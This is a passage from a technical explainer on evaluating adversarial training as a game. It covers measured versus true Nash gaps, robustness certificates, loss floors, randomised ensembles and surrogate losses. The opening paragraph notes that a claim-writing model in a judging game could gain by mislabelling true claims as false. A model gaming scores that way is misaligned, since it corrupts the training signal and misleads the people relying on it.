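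They infer from the existence of an equilibrium that the game is a stable framework for learning. The one-feature game is a counterexample, because it has a pure equilibrium but alternating best responses still cycle. The judging model's accuracy did level off at about 65% after 2,000 training steps, which is evidence that this run was stable.

The scores can also be wrong, because the model that writes the claims decides which one counts as false, and nobody checks its choice. If it labels a true claim false, the judging model loses points for a correct answer. The writer can therefore gain by mislabelling claims, so an equilibrium of this game need not reward accurate judgement.

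## What a measured gap establishes

Few training methods for neural networks come with a proof that they converge, so researchers have to test how close a trained pair is to equilibrium. They attack the trained classifier $a^*$ as strongly as they can and train new classifiers on the data that the attack $b^*$ produces. Such a test can show that the tolerance $\delta$ is large, but rarely that it is small, because the definition of a δ-approximate equilibrium takes a supremum over all attacks and an infimum over all classifiers, and an experiment covers only some of each.

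As before, let $W(a^*)$ be the worst-case loss of the classifier and $S(b^*)$ the loss that the attack secures against every classifier. The strongest attack found causes some loss $\hat W\le W(a^*)$, and the best retrained classifier has some loss $\hat S\ge S(b^*)$. Therefore

$$\hat W-\hat S\;\le\;W(a^*)-S(b^*)=N(a^*,b^*),$$

so *the measured Nash gap is a lower bound on the true one*. Further searching can raise it but not lower it, and a team that searches less will report a smaller gap.

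### A bracketing example

Suppose the strongest attack found gives a classifier an error rate of 0.44, and the best classifier retrained on the attacked data has an error rate of 0.40. The measured Nash gap is 0.04. On this evidence alone, the true gap could be anything from 0.04 to 1.

Now suppose that a proof certifies that no attack can raise the classifier's error rate above 0.60, and that a theoretical argument shows that no classifier at all can have an error rate below 0.10 on the attacked data. If $b^*$ is the attack that was found, the payoff at the pair is 0.44, and the bounds are:

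| Quantity | At least | At most |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case loss $W(a^*)$ | 0.44 (found attack) | 0.60 (certificate) |
| Secured loss $S(b^*)$ | 0.10 (theoretical floor) | 0.40 (retrained classifier) |
| Attacker's possible gain | 0 | 0.16 |
| Defender's possible gain | 0.04 | 0.34 |
| Nash gap | 0.04 | 0.50 |

The smallest valid $\delta$ is the larger of the two gains, so it lies between 0.04 and 0.34. Most of the uncertainty is in the defender's gain, because a better classifier might exist that nobody has trained.

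A defender who only wants a guarantee needs just the certificate that the error rate will not exceed 0.60. The floor helps the defender decide whether to keep looking for a better classifier.

### Randomised ensembles, evaluated twice

Pinot and colleagues' mixtures of two networks show how misleading a found attack can be. On CIFAR-10, as mentioned earlier, they reported an accuracy under attack of 0.55, compared with 0.42 for adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, they reported 0.40 compared with 0.26. Their evaluation was careful by the standards of the time. They ran the attack for five times as many steps as in training and calculated the mixture's expected accuracy exactly instead of sampling it. They also stated that their method gives no certified accuracy.

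Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, trained mixtures with the same method and tested them with both the earlier kind of attack and one better suited to randomised classifiers. The table gives some of the accuracies under attack, for a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR and 4/255 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

| Data and network | One adversarially trained network | Mixture, earlier evaluation | Mixture, better-suited evaluation |
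|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 45.66% | 61.10% | 40.71% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 51.73% | 61.61% | 47.43% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 22.29% | 33.37% | 17.45% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 24.33% | 35.92% | 19.54% |

Under the new evaluation, the mixture did worse than the single network in all sixteen of Dbouk and Shanbhag's comparisons. The single networks faced a standard attack instead of the new one, so the results are not strictly comparable. But Dbouk and Shanbhag also varied the mixing probabilities, and under the new evaluation the best choice was always to use only the adversarially trained network.

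In the first row, the mixture's error rate was 0.389 against the earlier attack and 0.593 against the new one. The attacker therefore gains 0.204 by switching, so the mixture and the earlier attack are not a δ-approximate equilibrium for any $\delta$ below 0.204. Treating the earlier attack as a best response would have put this gain at 0. The new attack is only the strongest one found, so the smallest valid $\delta$ may be larger than 0.204.

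These were newly trained mixtures, not the original ones. An inequality from the 2023 paper by Dbouk and Shanbhag gives a bound for the original figures without a new attack. Suppose the first network's accuracy under attack is 0.46 and the attacker can fool the second network on every image. The mixture uses the first network with probability 0.8.

- On the 54% of images where the attacker can fool the first network, an attack on it succeeds with probability at least 0.8.
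- On the other 46%, an attack on the second network succeeds with probability at least 0.2.

The worst-case error rate is then at least $0.54\cdot0.8+0.46\cdot0.2\approx0.52$. The reported accuracy of 0.55 corresponds to an error rate of 0.45, so the attacker could have raised the error rate by at least 0.07.

Better-trained mixtures do seem to have an advantage. In the 2023 paper, a mixture of five ResNet-20 networks reached 47.35% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a version of the better-suited attack, compared with 41.99% for one adversarially trained network. Five independently trained networks reached 45.77%, so most of the improvement came from having several networks rather than the new training method. A stronger attack could still lower these accuracies.

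### What supplies the missing bounds

#### Certificates for the supremum

A robustness certificate is a proof that no perturbation within the budget changes a classifier's answer on a given input. For a linear classifier, the proof only requires checking that the input's distance from the boundary exceeds the budget. A common method for large networks is *randomised smoothing*. Dbouk and Shanbhag say it gives a tight guarantee for Euclidean distance and was the first certified defence feasible on ImageNet.

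The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise to the input and returns the label that the network gives most often. If that label has probability $p>1/2$ under noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, no perturbation shorter than $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ can change the label, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.9$, the guaranteed distance is 0.64.

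The worst-case loss is at most the fraction of test inputs that the classifier either mislabels or has no certificate for. In the bracketing example, 44% of inputs have a successful attack, 40% have a certificate, and the other 16% have neither. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, which may be less accurate than the original network on unaltered inputs.

#### Floors for the infimum

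The floor is easy to calculate for a fixed attack on a finite data set. At each position, the best classifier outputs the most common label and misclassifies the points with other labels. But attacks on images seldom move two images to the same position, so this floor is usually 0. Getting a positive floor such as 0.10 requires knowing the underlying distribution or designing an attack to make the classes coincide.

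Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification...*, use linear programming to calculate a related lower bound, the lowest worst-case loss that any classifier, including a randomised one, can achieve for a given data set and budget. This bounds the value of the game on that data set, not $S(b^*)$. If $b^*$ is a poor attack, some classifier's loss against it may be much lower than the value.

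Suppose the floor on the value is 0.30 in the bracketing example. Using it in place of 0.10 would bound the Nash gap by $0.60-0.30=0.30$, which is wrong for the attack $b^*$. The bound becomes correct if we replace $b^*$ with an optimal attack, which the dual of the linear program provides. Every classifier has a loss of at least 0.30 against that attack, so the new pair has a Nash gap of at most 0.30. The floor also implies that the classifier's worst-case loss is at most 0.30 above the best possible, whichever attack the experiment used.

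The full program can be too large to solve, so Dai and colleagues also ignore conflicts among more than $m$ points, which gives a weaker but still valid lower bound on the optimal loss. This is equivalent to a game where the classifier receives a list of $m$ possible labels that includes the correct one. They also use a quickly computed upper bound on the optimal loss, and report that the two bounds are nearly equal at the budgets used in practice. They find that adversarially trained networks are much further from the optimum with many classes than with two.

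For cross-entropy, the floors of García Trillos and García Trillos play the same role. The 0-1 loss is never greater than the cross-entropy, so a floor for the 0-1 loss is also valid for cross-entropy, though usually too low. They also define a family of losses between the two, whose floors are tighter than the 0-1 floor and may be easier to compute than the cross-entropy floor. Their largest experiment used 200 handwritten digits from four classes. Even at that size, the solver did not converge for cross-entropy at large budgets when distance was measured as the largest change to any pixel.

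### Sampling error

All these numbers come from finite samples. With 10,000 test images, an error rate of 0.44 has a 95% margin of error of about 0.01, and with 1,000 images it is about 0.03. The measured gap of 0.04 compares two classifiers on the same altered images, so its margin depends on how often one is wrong and the other is right. If this happens on 10% of the images, the margin with 1,000 images is about 0.02.

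Other errors don't average out. If researchers train many classifiers and pick the one with the lowest error on the test set, that low error is partly due to chance and $\hat S$ is too low. The measured gap may then exceed the true one, so it is no longer a lower bound. Testing a retrained classifier on its own training images causes the same problem, because a large network can memorise them. Using fresh test images avoids the problem in both cases.

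Trying many attacks on each image and keeping the worst introduces a similar bias when the classifier is randomised and its error probability is estimated from a few draws, because the attack that looks worst may only have had lucky draws. The studies of mixtures avoid this bias by using exact expected accuracies. The bias also doesn't arise for a deterministic classifier, because every error found is real.

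### Surrogate loss against classification error

A small Nash gap in a surrogate loss such as cross-entropy does not imply a small Nash gap in the error rate. For both players, the gain available from deviating can differ between the two losses.

#### The attacker's side

Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, show that even a perfect search on the surrogate can miss an error. With ten classes, suppose the attacker can alter an image in two ways:

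| | Probability of the correct label | Highest probability of a wrong label | Cross-entropy | Error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First alteration | 0.11 | 0.10 | 2.21 | No |
| Second alteration | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.71 | Yes |

An attacker who maximises the cross-entropy chooses the first and causes no error. This mismatch can occur only at intermediate cross-entropies. A cross-entropy below $\ln2\approx0.69$ rules out an error, because the correct label then has a probability above 1/2, and with ten classes a cross-entropy above $\ln10\approx2.30$ guarantees an error. With two classes both thresholds equal $\ln2$, so for a single network an attack that maximises the cross-entropy also finds an error if there is one.

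For a mixture of networks, the problem returns even with two classes. Suppose the defender picks one of two networks by a coin flip and uses the logistic loss. At one position, both networks give the correct label a score of 0.1, so the average loss is 0.64 and neither makes an error. At another position, the scores are −0.5 and 5. The average loss is lower, at 0.49, but the first network is wrong, so the chance of an error is 1/2.

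This mismatch affected the earlier evaluation of randomised ensembles. Dbouk and Shanbhag gave that attack ten random starts instead of one, which can only increase the average loss it reaches. The mixture's accuracy was 62.95% with ten starts and 62.80% with one, so the extra starts did not produce more errors.

#### The defender's side

In the earlier counterexample with both classes spread over the same ball, suppose the scores have size 0.01. The worst-case exponential loss is $e^{0.01}\approx1.01$. If the attacker leaves the data alone, no classifier can get the loss below 1, because the classes are identical, so the surrogate Nash gap is about 0.01. In classification error, the same classifier and attack have a Nash gap of 1/2, the difference between a worst-case error rate of 1 and a constant classifier's 1/2.

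*Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* shows when a surrogate gap is informative. For any non-increasing loss $\phi$ with $\phi(0)>0$, the adversarial error rate is at most the worst-case surrogate loss divided by $\phi(0)$, because the loss on every error is at least $\phi(0)$. A certified worst-case logistic loss of 0.07 therefore guarantees an error rate of at most about 0.10, but a loss of 0.07 under an attack found by search does not.

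When the surrogate loss is not close to zero, one can use the paper's bound for data whose class probabilities stay at least $\alpha$ away from 1/2 under an optimal attack. In the earlier example, with the exponential loss and $\alpha=0.3$, the factor was 5 without an attack. The theorem multiplies this factor by $(3+\sqrt5)/2$ to account for the attack, which gives about 13. A surrogate Nash gap of 0.01 then guarantees an adversarial error rate within about 0.13 of the optimum. Which data distributions satisfy the condition is an open question.

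The *ρ-margin loss* avoids the condition. It is 1 for negative scores, falls linearly to 0 as the score rises from 0 to $\rho$, and stays at 0 after that. The paper cites an earlier result that the excess error rate is at most the excess ρ-margin risk for every data distribution. But the loss isn't convex, and it is flat for misclassified points, so its gradient is no use for training there.

#### Giving the players different objectives

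Robey and colleagues respond by changing the attacker's objective. The defender still minimises the cross-entropy, which bounds the error rate from above up to a constant factor, but the attacker now maximises the highest wrong-class score minus the correct-class score. This difference is positive exactly when the network makes an error, so maximising it finds an error whenever one exists, although in practice the search is imperfect.

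Robey and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. At the best point in training, their method and standard adversarial training had almost the same accuracy under a strong independent attack, 44.32% and 44.36%. By the end of training, the standard network had fallen to 42.62% and theirs only to 44.12%. Under another attack, the standard network fell from 45.91% to 39.45%, and theirs from 45.22% to 45.00%. They conclude that the surrogate causes the deterioration in standard training. The results fit this explanation, but they come from one kind of network and one data set.

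The new game is not zero-sum. The two players' gains are in different units, so the payoff no longer cancels when we add them, and the guarantees that relate $\delta$ to a value do not apply. One can still evaluate the resulting classifier and attack in the original game by computing both $\hat W$ and $\hat S$ from the error rate, whatever objectives the training used.

### Monitoring training

In games with a payoff table, a program can compute both best responses exactly, so researchers can track the true Nash gap as an algorithm runs. Do and colleagues tracked the gap this way in their 2026 work on quantum circuits. Papers on games such as poker often report *exploitability*, which for two players is usually half the Nash gap.

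With neural networks, researchers mostly measure how much the attacker could gain by changing strategy, and they find only a lower bound. In the driving test described earlier, for example, the attacker could have lowered the average reward by a further 2.3 by choosing the most damaging of the listed candidate movements, and perhaps by more with movements that were not listed.

A fall in accuracy under attack during training is a reliable warning, because the errors are real. Stable or rising accuracy is harder to interpret, since the classifier may have adapted to the particular attack. Robey and colleagues trained one network against a fast, single-step attack. Between the best point in training and the end, its accuracy under that attack barely changed, from 94.26% to 94.22%, but its accuracy under a ten-step attack fell from 42.64% to 1.49%.

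The single-step figures were a sign that something was wrong. The network's accuracy on unaltered images was 81.96% at the best point and 75.43% at the end, so it made more errors on those images than on images altered by the single-step attack.
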